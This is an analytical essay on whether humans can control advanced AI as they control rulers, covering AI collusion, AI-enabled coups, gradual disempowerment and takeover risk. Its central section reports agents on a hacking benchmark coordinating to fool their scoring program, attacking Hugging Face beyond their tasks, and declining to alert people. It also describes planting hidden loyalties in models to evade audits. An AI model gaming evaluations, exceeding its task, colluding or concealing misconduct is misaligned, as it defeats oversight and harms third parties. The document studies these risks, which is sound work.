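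Rich countries mostly keep their promises to the old, but workers there expect to grow old themselves, many of them love somebody who already has, and pensioners vote. AIs will never become human pensioners, which weakens the comparison with retirement. Carlsmith (2024), in *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?*, makes the more basic objection that Hanson gives too little reason to think the law would still bind AIs once they held most of the hard power. Powerful groups have often upheld the law among themselves and denied its protection to others. European settlers in North America, for example, enforced one another's property rights while taking land from the people who already lived there.

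In AXRP's *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025), the legal scholar Peter Salib proposes giving AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue, as companies already can. An AI without these rights can't keep anything it earns, and people may delete it at any time. People and AIs may then each do best by striking first, even though both would prefer peace. Trade would give both sides something to lose from conflict. This could work while people still have something AIs want and courts can enforce rulings against AIs. Both conditions get harder to meet as the gap in ability between AIs and people grows.

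### How a balance could fail

One AI might get too far ahead of the others. Arbital describes a leading project that is only two months ahead of the next one when its AI begins to improve itself. If an AI's ability doubles once a year, the leader is about 12% more able than its nearest rival. If it doubles every month, the leader is four times as able, and if it doubles every week, about 400 times. But ability isn't the same as power, and factories and armies can't double every week, so rivals might still have time to combine against the leader if they noticed its lead.

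One ambitious member may also be enough to upset a balance of power. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) conjectures that if even one of several human-level or stronger AIs gains by seizing power, some conflict will follow. Strong rivals can help make seizing power too risky, but this deterrence has to work on every AI powerful enough to try.

The AIs could also cooperate with one another against people. Companies do this when they fix prices, and AI can do it without a secret meeting. According to *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026), AI agents that set prices can settle on prices above the competitive level by themselves, and it may be impossible to ascribe intent to such an agent in the traditional sense. That makes it harder to apply laws that require an agreement between the parties.

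*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) argues that collusion is easier among agents that resemble one another, meet repeatedly and have similar objectives. Agents built on the same underlying model are more likely to arrive at the same arrangement without discussing it. The paper recommends mixing models from different developers and regularly adding new agents that haven't learned the group's habits. Copies of one model would guard one another poorly, much like Rost's checks, which fail together because they rely on the same people.

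AIs from competing developers may not differ much, because the developers train them on much of the same text, use similar methods and hire one another's researchers. Still, competition authorities have broken up many cartels by offering leniency to the first member that confesses, and developers could similarly reward an AI for reporting others. This would work best if the AIs had different aims and could expect people to deliver the promised reward.

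Even a stable balance might not protect people. Between 1772 and 1795 Russia, Prussia and Austria preserved the balance among themselves partly by dividing up all of Poland. During the Cold War the United States and the Soviet Union avoided a direct war, but millions died in Korea, Vietnam and other countries where they backed opposite sides. Evenly matched superintelligences could make similar bargains, or fight over data centres and power stations that people need to live. A balance therefore reduces the need for alignment but doesn't remove it, because people would be safe only if at least one of the stronger AIs had the goal of protecting them.

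### What 1,200 agents did in July 2026

The best evidence about how AI agents organise themselves comes from the attack on Hugging Face. On 8 July 2026 OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent was supposed to work alone on one task. The test's designers estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs can't be broken into in the intended way, so many agents had an impossible task.

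*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that some agents with impossible tasks then looked for ways to cheat and found traces of others doing the same. One agent set up a message board. By 13 July, its roughly 1,200 users had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, mostly about how to fool the program that would score them. The attack grew out of that effort, and about 700 of the users joined it.

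OpenAI didn't know its agents were doing this, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That counts against Hanson's expectation that liable companies will watch their systems closely, at least in this case.

The agents built something like a company. When the agent that founded the board ran short of computing budget, it passed its work to a newer agent with a bigger budget. The newer agent sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Investigators picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had at some point received work that traced back to this coordinator. The agents also invented rules for pausing or vetoing jobs. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) describes the result as a sprawling hierarchy.

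The agents were not very well organized. They overwrote one another's work, accidentally impersonated one another, and complained about it. One announced a risky step, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when none did.

Some agents ran experiments for the group that would probably make them fail their own tasks, and others pressed them to go through with it. Human conspiracies usually struggle to find volunteers for this, because everyone would rather someone else took the risk. Wijk and colleagues saw no such free-riding. But many volunteers had little to lose, because they had little computing budget left or thought they had already spoiled their chance of a passing score. Most of the agents also wanted the same thing, a way to cheat that would work on any task. When the investigators had an AI classify the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack, 97 showed interest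 in the scoring program and only 21 in helping their peers.

Human conspirators run the risk that someone will inform on them, but these agents apparently didn't. Of 533 agents already established on the board when the attack began, more than 90% soon took part. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some doubted that it was ethical. One wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another called the attack malicious and stayed out of it. In about 1,300 transcripts, the investigators found between three and six agents that considered alerting people, and none that did.

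The agents occasionally restrained one another. One asked the board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset to request access. Another vetoed the idea because it would mean manipulating a real person, and the first agent dropped it. So an AI can act as a check on another AI, but the whole group was breaking a more important rule at the time than the one this agent upheld.

### What the break-in shows about collusion

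About 95% of the agents were copies of one internal OpenAI model, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol, also made by OpenAI, so this was not a case of rival AIs joining forces against humanity. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the main model as a research prototype that was never meant for release. One researcher told the investigators that agents had been trained to work together in some settings, which might partly explain their eagerness to cooperate. Nobody has run the equivalent experiment with equal numbers of agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, each with something to gain by exposing the others.

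The incident is much stronger evidence about copies. Giving them separate tasks and separate computers did not keep them apart, and none of the hundreds of copies reported the others. A developer that runs a thousand copies of a model shouldn't rely on some of them to report the rest.

Some of the reasons agents stayed silent may be easy to fix. A few saw no way to reach a person, and others thought reporting wasn't their job or posted their concerns on the message board instead. Developers could give all agents a simple way to raise an alarm and train them to use it. Companies have hotlines for the same reason, although employees use them mainly when they trust whoever answers.

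The three investigators had six days at OpenAI and too much text to read themselves, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of it, although copies of that model had joined the attack. It often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing, and in one case failed to make clear that an agent's conduct was malicious and deceptive. The investigators didn't catch it lying deliberately, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed. They also warn that their AI analysts may have made the agents look better coordinated than they were. A model from another developer would have been a more independent check.

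*The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026) is more pessimistic than the joint report. Cotra, one of the three investigators, thinks the incident was more than halfway from the cheating seen six months earlier to a full AI takeover. In August she expected that within six months leading agents would probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. They could then recruit newer models, weaken the company's monitoring and wait until governments depended on them.

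That forecast extrapolates from a real and rapid change in what agents can do together, but it is less clear that their aims are changing in the same way. Before the attack, METR reported in its *June 2026 progress report* (2026) that it knew of no agents taking egregious actions to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios. In July the agents were trying to get a passing score. They worked hard to fool the scoring program but seldom tried to hide from people. Agents with a longer-term aim would have more reason to do both, and the July agents had already worked out much of the organisation such agents would need.

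## How AI could free powerful people from control

The agents that attacked Hugging Face divided the work, took risks for one another and never informed on the group. They weren't acting for a human leader, but a general who commanded a thousand agents like these would have a large conspiracy whose members wouldn't reveal it, which few plotters have ever had.

How easily people can control AI affects how easily they can control one another. Most checks on presidents and company founders depend on subordinates who can refuse orders, leak information or quit. An AI that did those subordinates' jobs and obeyed every order would remove those checks.

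Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, examine how one person or a small group could use AI to seize a country, even an established democracy. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, published their report. The three consider AI that surpasses top human experts at tasks such as designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking, and they make no claim about how many leaders would want to use it this way. In a post introducing the report, Davidson and colleagues compare such a coup with an AI takeover:

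| Step | AI takeover | AI-enabled coup |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | People develop superhuman AI | People develop superhuman AI |
| 2 | The AI is misaligned and seeks power | A small group controls the AI |
| 3 | The AI seizes power for itself | The AI seizes power for the group |

Solving alignment would block the first route at step 2, but it could make the second route easier, because a plotter needs AI he can rely on. A coup could still happen if alignment weren't solved, because a leader might wrongly believe that his AI was loyal and take power with its help. The AI could then take power from him later.

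### An army that wouldn't refuse

Even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers. The first mechanism Davidson and colleagues describe is a workforce of AI systems loyal to one leader. In selectorate theory, such a workforce would shrink the winning coalition, the group whose support a leader needs to stay in power, perhaps to a single person.

AI could free powerful people from control without anyone planning a coup. An AI company might train the AI that replaces its senior engineers to follow any legal instruction, because managers think further ethical limits would hurt productivity. During a crisis, an army might rush to buy robots that obey both the law and the head of state, without settling which comes first. Or a popular president might replace officials with AI that puts his directives first, while judges under pressure let him.

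Leaders have a right to give most of these orders, so it is hard to write a rule that stops only the illegitimate ones. A human officer who doubts an order can check the facts by calling a colleague or looking outside. But an AI may have only the information the leader gives it, and the leader could train it on false reports of an uprising.

Obedient machines could also tempt leaders to rebel when they otherwise wouldn't. The ambitious aide in the earlier example rebels once his chance of success exceeds 40%. Suppose he needs ten commanders to join him, and each has an 80% chance of agreeing. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten agree is 0.8^10, or about 11%, so he stays loyal. If machines that obey him replace the units of eight commanders, he has to persuade only the other two. His chance of success is then 0.8^2, or 64%, which is above his threshold, so he rebels.

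After a coup, AI could help the new ruler keep power. Strikes would achieve little if machines did the work, and the ruler could use AI to replace even the allies who had helped him. His death might also be a weaker check on his power, because he could leave behind AI systems that kept pursuing his goals.

Robots can't yet do everything soldiers do, but a plotter wouldn't need to replace a whole army. Some past coups succeeded with a few battalions that kept other forces from intervening, so even a partly automated army could be dangerous. Davidson and colleagues cite a rough estimate that humanoid robots cost about $18 an hour to run and could cost less than $1 after mass production, though they would still have to be good at the job.

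### Hidden loyalties

If the public wouldn't accept an army openly loyal to one man, he could try to make it secretly loyal. Davidson and colleagues think the head of an AI company would be best placed to do this. He could tell the AI systems that develop the company's next model to make it loyal to him. That model would make its successor loyal to him too, and eventually the armed forces might buy a version that passed every security test. Altering one model would compromise all its copies.

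*How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* (Kastner, 2025) describes a scenario in which a chief executive uses unmonitored AI assistants to get past his company's security and plant loyalty to himself in successive models. Once the models are in wide use, they help him neutralise competitors through government-ordered mergers.

Researchers have already trained "sleeper agents", models that hide a goal until they can act on it. In 2025, however, Davidson and colleagues considered such deception basic and easy to discover. They also thought that planting a hidden loyalty in a leading model would take so much technical work that other staff would probably notice. They expect this protection to weaken when AI does most of the development work, especially if outside auditors have weaker AI than the company they audit.

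It isn't clear that someone who gave an AI a secret loyalty could keep auditors from finding it. METR couldn't confidently rule out misalignment in Anthropic's models, and a deliberately hidden loyalty might be harder to find, because the plotter could tamper with the evidence. But he would also have had to change the training data or the code, which an auditor with full access could inspect. Better tools for reading neural networks would help the auditor too.

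### Exclusive access

The third mechanism is exclusive access to AI that is much more capable than anyone else's. Davidson and colleagues estimate how many copies the largest AI company could run in 2030 if its AI used computing power as efficiently as a human brain:

copies = company's computing power / computing power of one brain = 10^23 / (10^13 to 10^17)

The result is between 1 million and 10 billion copies, and the upper figure is more than the number of people alive. The range is wide because nobody knows how much computation a brain does.

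A leader with sole control of an AI workforce could have it hack into robots the army already owns, or design new weapons without human engineers who might alert the press. The leader could also have it search the constitution for weaknesses. Presidents who fight their term limits usually win even with human lawyers, so better legal advice from AI is a realistic danger even without robot soldiers.

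Competition is the main protection for now. In June, Cotra (2026) noted in *Could a company overpower nations?* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all stayed within a few months of one another. She fears that one company could pull away if AI starts to improve itself quickly. Amazon, Microsoft and Google already control more than two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity, according to *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*. This concentration makes a monopoly easier to imagine, although the three companies can still refuse to work together.

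Exclusive access could arise inside a company even if its rivals kept up. An executive who feared theft might restrict the newest model to a handful of people. This would be sensible security, but fewer people would be able to notice if he misused the model.

### Safeguards and their cost

Davidson and colleagues recommend safeguards against each mechanism:

| Mechanism | What developers could do | What governments could do |
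|---|---|---|
| Open loyalty to one leader | Train AI to follow the law and refuse to help with coups | Buy military AI from several suppliers, and let no one person direct enough of it to stage a coup |
| Hidden loyalty | Have auditors inspect the model, its training data and the code, and stop even senior executives from tampering with them | Require such audits, and employ experts in both the executive and the legislature |
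| Exclusive access | Share information about what the models can do, and give several independent bodies access to them | Avoid putting all frontier work into one project unless other risks make it necessary |

A leader who wanted to seize power would probably try to scrap these rules first. Davidson and colleagues agree, but argue that he couldn't remove all of them alone, and that he might never consider a coup unless he saw a clear opportunity. They also think that powerful people have good reason to support strict rules when they don't know which of them will end up with the most power. This argument is most persuasive while several companies and countries are closely matched, because a leader who expects to win has less reason to support such rules.

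Some of the safeguards conflict with human control over AI. An AI that always obeys its overseers will obey one who wants to be a dictator, but if it refuses orders it judges illegal, its overseers have less control when it judges wrongly.

One compromise is an AI that may refuse to act but never resists shutdown or retraining. A police officer can similarly refuse to fire on a crowd without trying to stop the government from dismissing him. But a dictator could retrain the AI until it would fire, so the power to retrain would have to belong to several people who didn't answer to him. Sharing that power would also slow down an honest operator who had found a dangerous fault.

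Choosing between one AI project and several involves a similar tradeoff. A single project could take its time over safety without worrying about a rival, but no one else would have as much power as whoever ran it.

### Losing influence without a coup

People could also lose control of governments and companies without anyone trying to take it from them. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well largely because they need people to function, and that this reason disappears as AI replaces people.

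Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two kinds of influence. People use explicit influence when they vote, strike or boycott a company. They also have implicit influence because others need their work and spending. A café serves coffee to people who can pay for it, most of whom earned the money by working. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of economic output, and Kulveit and colleagues estimate that about 60% of output had gone to workers for more than a century. If AI did most of the work, workers would receive much less of that money, and businesses would have less reason to care what people wanted.

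States could change in the same way. A government that depends on its citizens' taxes and labour has a practical reason to educate them and listen to them. A government funded by taxes on AI companies would have less reason to do so, like one funded by oil. If machines also did the work of its soldiers and officials, fewer people could refuse its orders.

No single person has to want this result. A company that keeps people in charge of every decision may lose customers to one that lets AI decide faster. Young people may stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, which would make employers depend on AI sooner. Rich AI companies can then lobby against laws that would protect human jobs. Kulveit and colleagues think people might therefore fail to stop the process even if they noticed it, because the state they turned to would be under pressure from the same companies.

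In relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable but have less say. Suppose people begin with all the income in an economy, which then grows tenfold while their total income doubles. They are richer, but their share has fallen to 20%, and AI systems or their owners decide how to spend the other 80%.

In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs. If demand from data centres and power stations raised the price of land fivefold in the same example, people could afford only 40% as much land as before. Kulveit and colleagues think that such a process could end in extinction and that no one has a plausible concrete plan for stopping it. They add that making each AI obey its designer wouldn't be enough.

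Rose Hadshar, who co-wrote the coup report, describes a version in which a few people end up with power in an interview with the careers advice organization 80,000 Hours. Elections continue, and voters choose whichever candidate offers them the best material benefits. Behind the scenes, a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment and shape what people believe. Voters don't object because they are getting richer.

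### Would people really let it happen?

Norway's government gets a great deal of money from oil and gas, but it remains democratic and spends generously on its citizens. Norway already had strong democratic institutions when it found oil in 1969, so perhaps countries that decide early who owns the wealth from AI can also keep governments that serve their citizens. The comparison is incomplete because Norway's government still needs Norwegian police, soldiers and civil servants, and nobody has seen a state that could do without nearly all of them.

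People could also keep an income by owning shares in AI companies or taxing their profits. Kulveit and colleagues accept that this could keep people well off for a while. But the income would protect people's influence only as long as they could enforce their property rights and tax laws, which would be harder if AI systems or a few owners controlled the means of enforcement.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose influence. Mass unemployment might well cause riots, bankruptcies or new laws that slow AI down. This is a good objection to treating the process as inevitable, but it is less reassuring if the disruption comes only after employers and armies already depend on AI, or if a rival country keeps developing it.

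AI could also strengthen the people who check the powerful. Page (2026) suggests in *AI and democracy* that citizens could use AI agents to test politicians' claims against the evidence and their past statements, which now takes time and expertise. Hadshar said in an interview with Qureshi that she wanted several branches of government to have access to the best AI.

These tools would mainly help with publicity, elections and courts, which depend on people understanding what a ruler is doing. They would do less to make up for the loss of soldiers who might have refused to fire. A citizen could prove that the president was breaking the law and still have nobody to enforce it.

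### The 23% estimate

*Paths to extreme power concentration*, by the LessWrong user nonplus (2026), puts the chance that fewer than 25 people control the future at about 23%. The estimate, published in Forethought's newsletter in November 2026, assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that alignment is solved.

Presidents, prime ministers and dictators account for most of that figure. The estimate gives the most weight to two routes. In one, an autocratic country pulls ahead of its democratic rivals in AI, and in the other, an elected leader teams up with a top AI company. The routes for AI company leaders come to only about 8%, mainly because governments would probably notice a company gaining that much power and could step in.

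This ranking fits the historical record fairly well. Heads of government already command soldiers and police, and even elected ones sometimes try to stay in office past their terms. The argument about companies is weaker if a chief executive can hide what he is doing, as in Kastner's scenario. Governments also don't always want to stop a powerful company, and in the second of the largest routes, the head of government becomes its partner.

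The figures are mostly personal judgement, and their ranges are wide. To produce them, nonplus combined gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs were more detailed gut estimates. Splitting a guess into parts can reveal a forgotten step, but the parts are still guesses, so the difference between 23% and, say, 15% means very little.

The 23% also isn't the overall chance of this outcome. A reader who gives superintelligence an 80% chance of arriving this century, and alignment a 50% chance of being solved if it does, would calculate:

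0.8 × 0.5 × 0.23 = about 9%

If superintelligence turned out to be perfectly controllable, nonplus would still expect nearly a one in four chance that a tiny group ended up controlling everyone else. Because the estimate assumes the AI can be controlled, it is useful for judging the common reply about powerful people. It leaves out any small group that takes power with AI it only believes to be aligned.

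### Who can overrule whom at Anthropic

AI companies already have to decide who can overrule their leaders. Anthropic set out its arrangement in the documents it filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, describes five classes of shares, including these four:

| Class | Who holds it | Voting power | Financial stake |
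|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, and the founders as individuals | One vote per share, but never more than 49.9% in total | Yes |
| F (a single share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% on almost everything shareholders decide, including the directors the trust doesn't choose | No |
| T (a single share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board | No |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires it | Yes |

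Public shareholders can't outvote the founders, even if they all vote the same way. If there is no majority among the founders, the Class F share follows the split among Class A votes, so the public can decide the result. But when all seven founders vote on a yes-or-no question, at least four will be on the same side, so four people can settle most shareholder votes at one of the world's leading AI companies.

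Anthropic's founders don't need to own much of the company to have a say over its Class F share. Dina (2026) reported in *Anthropic plans supervoting shares for its founders* that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, held only about 2% in August. Charles Guth held more of Loft, about 11%. Each Anthropic founder has pledged to give away 80% of their stake and can do so without losing their say over the Class F share. The founders' extra votes lapse if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days.

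The trust is the main check on the founders. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes it as an independent body of five people with no financial interest in the company. Four seats are filled, one by Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US central bank. Since a board normally hires and fires the chief executive, directors chosen by the trust could remove Amodei against the founders' wishes. The founders can't replace those directors with their own, but they can block many other decisions that need a shareholder vote.

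Before the filing, AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic hadn't published the details. The filing sets no end date for the trust's power, though it can be amended. If an amendment ever depended on an ordinary shareholder vote, the founders' votes would decide it.

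This structure protects the founders from investors who want quick profits at the expense of safety. It also prevents investors from stopping the founders if they make a reckless decision, so much depends on whether the trustees find out what is happening inside the company and are willing to act on it.

Their power also depends on employees. If the board dismissed a chief executive, employees would have to cancel his passwords and stop carrying out his orders. If AI systems secretly loyal to him ran the company's computers, the board could vote to dismiss him and still fail to remove him. The directors would need to have those systems audited for hidden loyalties before they tried.

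## What the comparison implies for catastrophic risk

Boards have failed to remove chief executives, and countries have failed to remove presidents and dictators. Humanity has survived all of these failures so far. People often infer that it would also survive an AI that nobody could control.

The inference needs three further claims, which have to be true of AI as well as of human rulers:

1. Failures of control stay limited, so that no single failure ruins everything.
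2. People can reverse a failure afterwards.
3. People have time to learn from one failure before a worse one happens.

### Why humanity has survived its rulers

No ruler has governed the whole world. Mao's famine killed tens of millions in China but hardly affected Brazil. Foreign armies could stop Hitler and Pol Pot because neither had conquered the rest of the world. Rulers also need living subjects to grow food, pay taxes and fight, so even the worst of them had a selfish reason to keep most people alive. An AI that could run its own mines, factories and power stations wouldn't have that reason.

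AI failures can be limited too. The attack on Hugging Face was serious, but it killed nobody. A badly aligned superintelligence might do only limited harm if people had kept it away from the computers and machinery it needed to spread.

The record of survival is weaker evidence than it seems, though. The Soviet Union tested its first nuclear weapon in 1949, ending the American monopoly, and no nuclear war has happened in the 77 years since. That would be very unlikely if the risk had been 10% a year. But at 1% a year, the chance of avoiding war for that long would be 0.99^77, or about 46%, so the record fits that level of risk quite well, and people may have survived nuclear-armed presidents partly through luck. Over a century, a 1% annual risk adds up to a 63% chance of war.

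### How long a failure would last

The longer a bad ruler stays in power, the more harm he does. If the chance of losing power each year is a constant p, the average time in power is 1/p years. A ruler with a 7% chance of losing power each year lasts about 14 years on average, and an agent with a 0.1% chance lasts about 1,000.

| | Ruler (7% a year) | Agent (0.1% a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Average time in power | 14 years | 1,000 years |
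| Still in power after 10 years | 48% | 99% |
| Still in power after 50 years | 3% | 95% |
| Still in power after 100 years | Less than 0.1% | 90% |
| Average total deaths, at 100,000 a year | 1.4 million | 100 million |

The two are equally cruel in any given year, but the second kills 70 times as many people.

Both percentages are only illustrations. National leaders last three to five years on average. Autocrats who survive their first years become much harder to remove, but they still grow old. An AI wouldn't age, and its yearly chance of losing power might fall as it took over the equipment and skills that people would need to oppose it. Nobody can measure that chance for a system that doesn't exist. It could be far higher than 0.1% if rival AIs were strong enough to intervene.

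If a dictator left behind AI that kept enforcing his wishes, his rule might also last much longer than past dictatorships. If either kind of ruler caused human extinction, the chance of reversal, p, would be zero because nobody would be left to attempt it.

### Whether people would have time to learn

Countries have improved their constitutions by studying how earlier ones failed. The United States adopted its two-term limit in 1951, six years after Franklin Roosevelt died in his fourth term. Because unstable governments had helped Hitler into office, West Germany's constitution allowed parliament to dismiss a chancellor only by electing a successor. This rule took effect in 1949, 16 years after Hitler took power and after a world war.

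Developers are learning faster than that, but the systems are changing faster too. According to the timeline in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026), agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI in May 2026, soon reached the internet, and began hacking other companies in July. OpenAI disclosed the problem only at the end of July, and outsiders learned in August that it was much worse than the company had first implied. So for about two months, nobody outside OpenAI could learn from the first escapes.

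If AI's ability doubled every four months and a new rule took a year to write, the rule would come into force when systems were eight times as capable as the one that prompted it. OpenAI had new safeguards in place within weeks, but they failed within another five weeks. The company then built a better shutdown system, so people also learned from a failure that did no catastrophic harm.

That kind of learning stops if one failure is fatal. MIRI expects that building superintelligence with anything like current methods would cause human extinction, leaving no second attempt. People who expect gradual progress think smaller failures would come first and give warning. They are probably right that there would be some such failures, though the AIs best at planning would tend to wait and give no warning.

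### Why the record can point the other way

If people are bad at controlling powerful agents, they have a reason not to create more of them. Let h be the chance that a human ruler causes a catastrophe this century, and a the chance that an uncontrolled AI does. If the two are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is:

1 − (1 − h)(1 − a)

If powerful people and superintelligent AI each have an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one of them does is 19%. Pointing out that presidents are already hard to control may give a good estimate of the risk from powerful people, but it doesn't show that the added risk from AI is small.

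This opposite inference has its own hidden premise, that adding AI leaves h unchanged. AI might help governments spot false missile warnings or help citizens expose a corrupt leader. If it cut h from 10% to 5% and added a new risk of only 3%, the total would fall to about 8%. But if it raised h to 20% by freeing rulers from the people who restrain them, and added the same 3% risk, the total would be about 22%. The second case seems at least as likely as the first, because obedient machines could replace soldiers and officials who might otherwise refuse an order.

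### Would a human takeover be worse?

Either kind of failure could leave one agent in charge of everybody. In an AI takeover, AI systems gain lasting power over humanity against its will. In a human takeover, one person or a small group does so with the help of AI. Tom Davidson, who also co-wrote the report on AI-enabled coups, argues in Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025) that a human takeover might well be worse. Forethought labels the piece a rough research note.

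Davidson starts by comparing the average person with the average AI. Evolution often rewarded selfishness in people, and they can still gain from it during their lives. Developers reward AI models for being helpful, honest and harmless, and can monitor them far more closely than anyone monitors a child. Davidson finds current models nicer, more patient and less selfish than people, and expects future ones to meet human moral standards better than a randomly chosen person would.

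But a randomly chosen person wouldn't try to take over the world. It is more useful to compare the kinds of people and the kinds of AI that would, and Davidson thinks both look worse in this comparison. In his note, he draws a narrow curve for human values and a wide one for AI values, because people know much less about what future AI will want. His curves have no numbers, so the numbers below are invented. Suppose that every agent has a moral score and that those scoring below 30 seize power if they can.

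| | Average score | Standard deviation | Share scoring below 30 | Average score of those below 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, if they vary little | 50 | 10 | 2% | 26 |
| People, if they vary a lot | 50 | 30 | 25% | 12 |
| AI systems | 60 | 30 | 16% | 14 |

In this comparison, the average AI is better than the average person. If people vary little, the AIs that seize power are still much worse than the people who do, but if people vary as much as AI systems, the people who seize power are slightly worse. The pleasantness of today's models is therefore very weak evidence about which group would be worse in power, since that depends on the worst AIs and the worst people.

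Davidson gives several reasons why that part of the human curve could be very bad. Someone who seized the world for himself would probably be unusually self-obsessed and callous. People also hurt others out of revenge or sadism, which seem less likely motives for an AI. A human ruler might make enormous mistakes that a smarter AI would avoid, though he could avoid many of them by taking the AI's advice. He might behave better once secure, because he would gain less from cruelty.

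Davidson also doubts that a single moral score determines who seizes power. An agent with excellent aims might still want power to pursue them, and respect for the law and for other people's freedom may be what stops it. If so, an AI takeover would show that developers had failed to make the AI accept correction, but it would be weaker evidence that they had failed to give it decent values.

The note's caveats weaken its case. Developers increasingly train models on automated tasks such as writing software, and reward them for results. This could produce drives such as using resources well and making progress every minute. Davidson accepts that an AI with those drives might use much of the future for things people would find worthless.

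Readers of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* debated that point on the forum LessWrong. One noted that networks trained by reward often learn a different goal from the one their trainers wanted. A second reader replied that this is mainly evidence about whether AI will care about what people tell it to, while Davidson's claim was that AI will care about things that human concepts can express. The second reader thought that researchers' limited success in interpreting networks did count against that claim. The first reader accepted the distinction. In simple cases, researchers can usually work out which goal a network has learned, such as identifying rulers instead of tumours, but the first reader expected this to become less true as systems grew more complex.

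The same critic thought an AI takeover was much more likely than a human one to end in extinction, because almost no competent person wants everyone dead, while a misaligned AI's goals could be almost anything. Another reader answered that nobody has had enough power to test this. Hitler protected his inner circle, but he needed it. The reader thought Hitler might plausibly have killed more than 95% of humanity if he could have replaced anyone on Earth with a machine he preferred. The critic replied that most of what people want beyond physical comfort involves other people, even if they only want to be feared, and that survivors of such a regime could one day change it.

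The most persuasive point in the exchange is the last one, that a brutal regime with survivors has some chance of ending, unlike extinction. AI could make that chance very small by keeping the regime in place, so the difference between the two takeovers is smaller than past dictatorships suggest, but the one that leaves survivors is still better. The exception would be a ruler who kept people alive to make them suffer, which one reader thought could be worse than extinction.

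### How the two risks combine

Reducing the chance of AI takeover can raise the chance of human takeover. Suppose the chance of AI takeover is a and, if AI does not take over, a tiny group has a 23% chance of gaining control, which is nonplus's estimate. The chance of human takeover is then (1 − a) × 23%.

| AI takeover (a) | Human takeover | Either one | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20.7% | 30.7% | 69.3% |
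| 50% | 11.5% | 61.5% | 38.5% |

This calculation makes four assumptions:

- Superintelligence arrives this century.
- AI takeover and human takeover can't both happen. If an AI later overthrows its owner, that counts only as an AI takeover.
- Whenever AI doesn't take over, alignment has been solved, which is the condition that nonplus set for the 23%.
- The 23% doesn't change with a.

Cutting the chance of AI takeover from 50% to 10% nearly doubles the chance of human takeover but halves the chance of a takeover of either kind. Each percentage point cut from the chance of AI takeover adds 0.23 points to the chance of human takeover. If outcomes without a takeover do no harm, the cut is worthwhile unless human takeover is more than 1/0.23, or about 4.3, times as bad as AI takeover. So someone could agree with Davidson that human takeover is somewhat worse and still want to prevent AI takeover.

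The last assumption is the doubtful one, because the way people reduce one risk can raise the other. Suppose governments put all frontier AI into one project and made it perfectly obedient to the project's head. That might cut a from 50% to 10% but raise the 23% to 60%. The chance of human takeover would then be 54% and the total would be 64%, slightly worse than before.

A LessWrong reader added that somebody deciding whether to work on alignment should compare a world that barely failed to solve it with one that barely succeeded, because those are the worlds the work could change. The AI in the world that barely failed would probably have some human values, so preventing its takeover would gain less than a comparison of average worlds suggests.

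### The dispute over handover

If human rulers are dangerous and AI might be kinder, people could deliberately give AI systems final authority over society's direction. This is called a handover, and it differs from a takeover because nobody has to seize power. The leaders of the main AI companies began to argue about handover in public in autumn 2026.

In a lecture at Harvard in October, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures and a former White House adviser, said the industry had quietly accepted that AI would take increasing control of governments and companies. He said people agreed because they "share the intuition that it is inevitable", not because they thought it good (Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026). Ball urged his audience to reject this consensus. In November he published the lecture on OpenAI's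 website as *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), presenting it as his own view and not necessarily the company's.

The psychiatrist Scott Alexander defended handing control to AI in his essay "Against Against Handover". Teslo (2026) reports in *Handing over humanity* that Alexander described several versions of this and seemed to favour the most extreme, which he named "God". If people built a godlike AI and were satisfied that it was fully aligned, he would "rather let it choose its own direction for itself and for humanity". In his view, people could simply ask it to arrange the world as it saw fit.

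A person building AI at a large company told Ruxandra Teslo, a scientist and writer who opposes handing control to AI, that permanent rule by a benevolent AI was not his preferred outcome. But he saw no alternative after superintelligence, and thought it much better than everyone dying. Teslo couldn't see what democracy would mean under such rule, or when most of humanity would have agreed to it.

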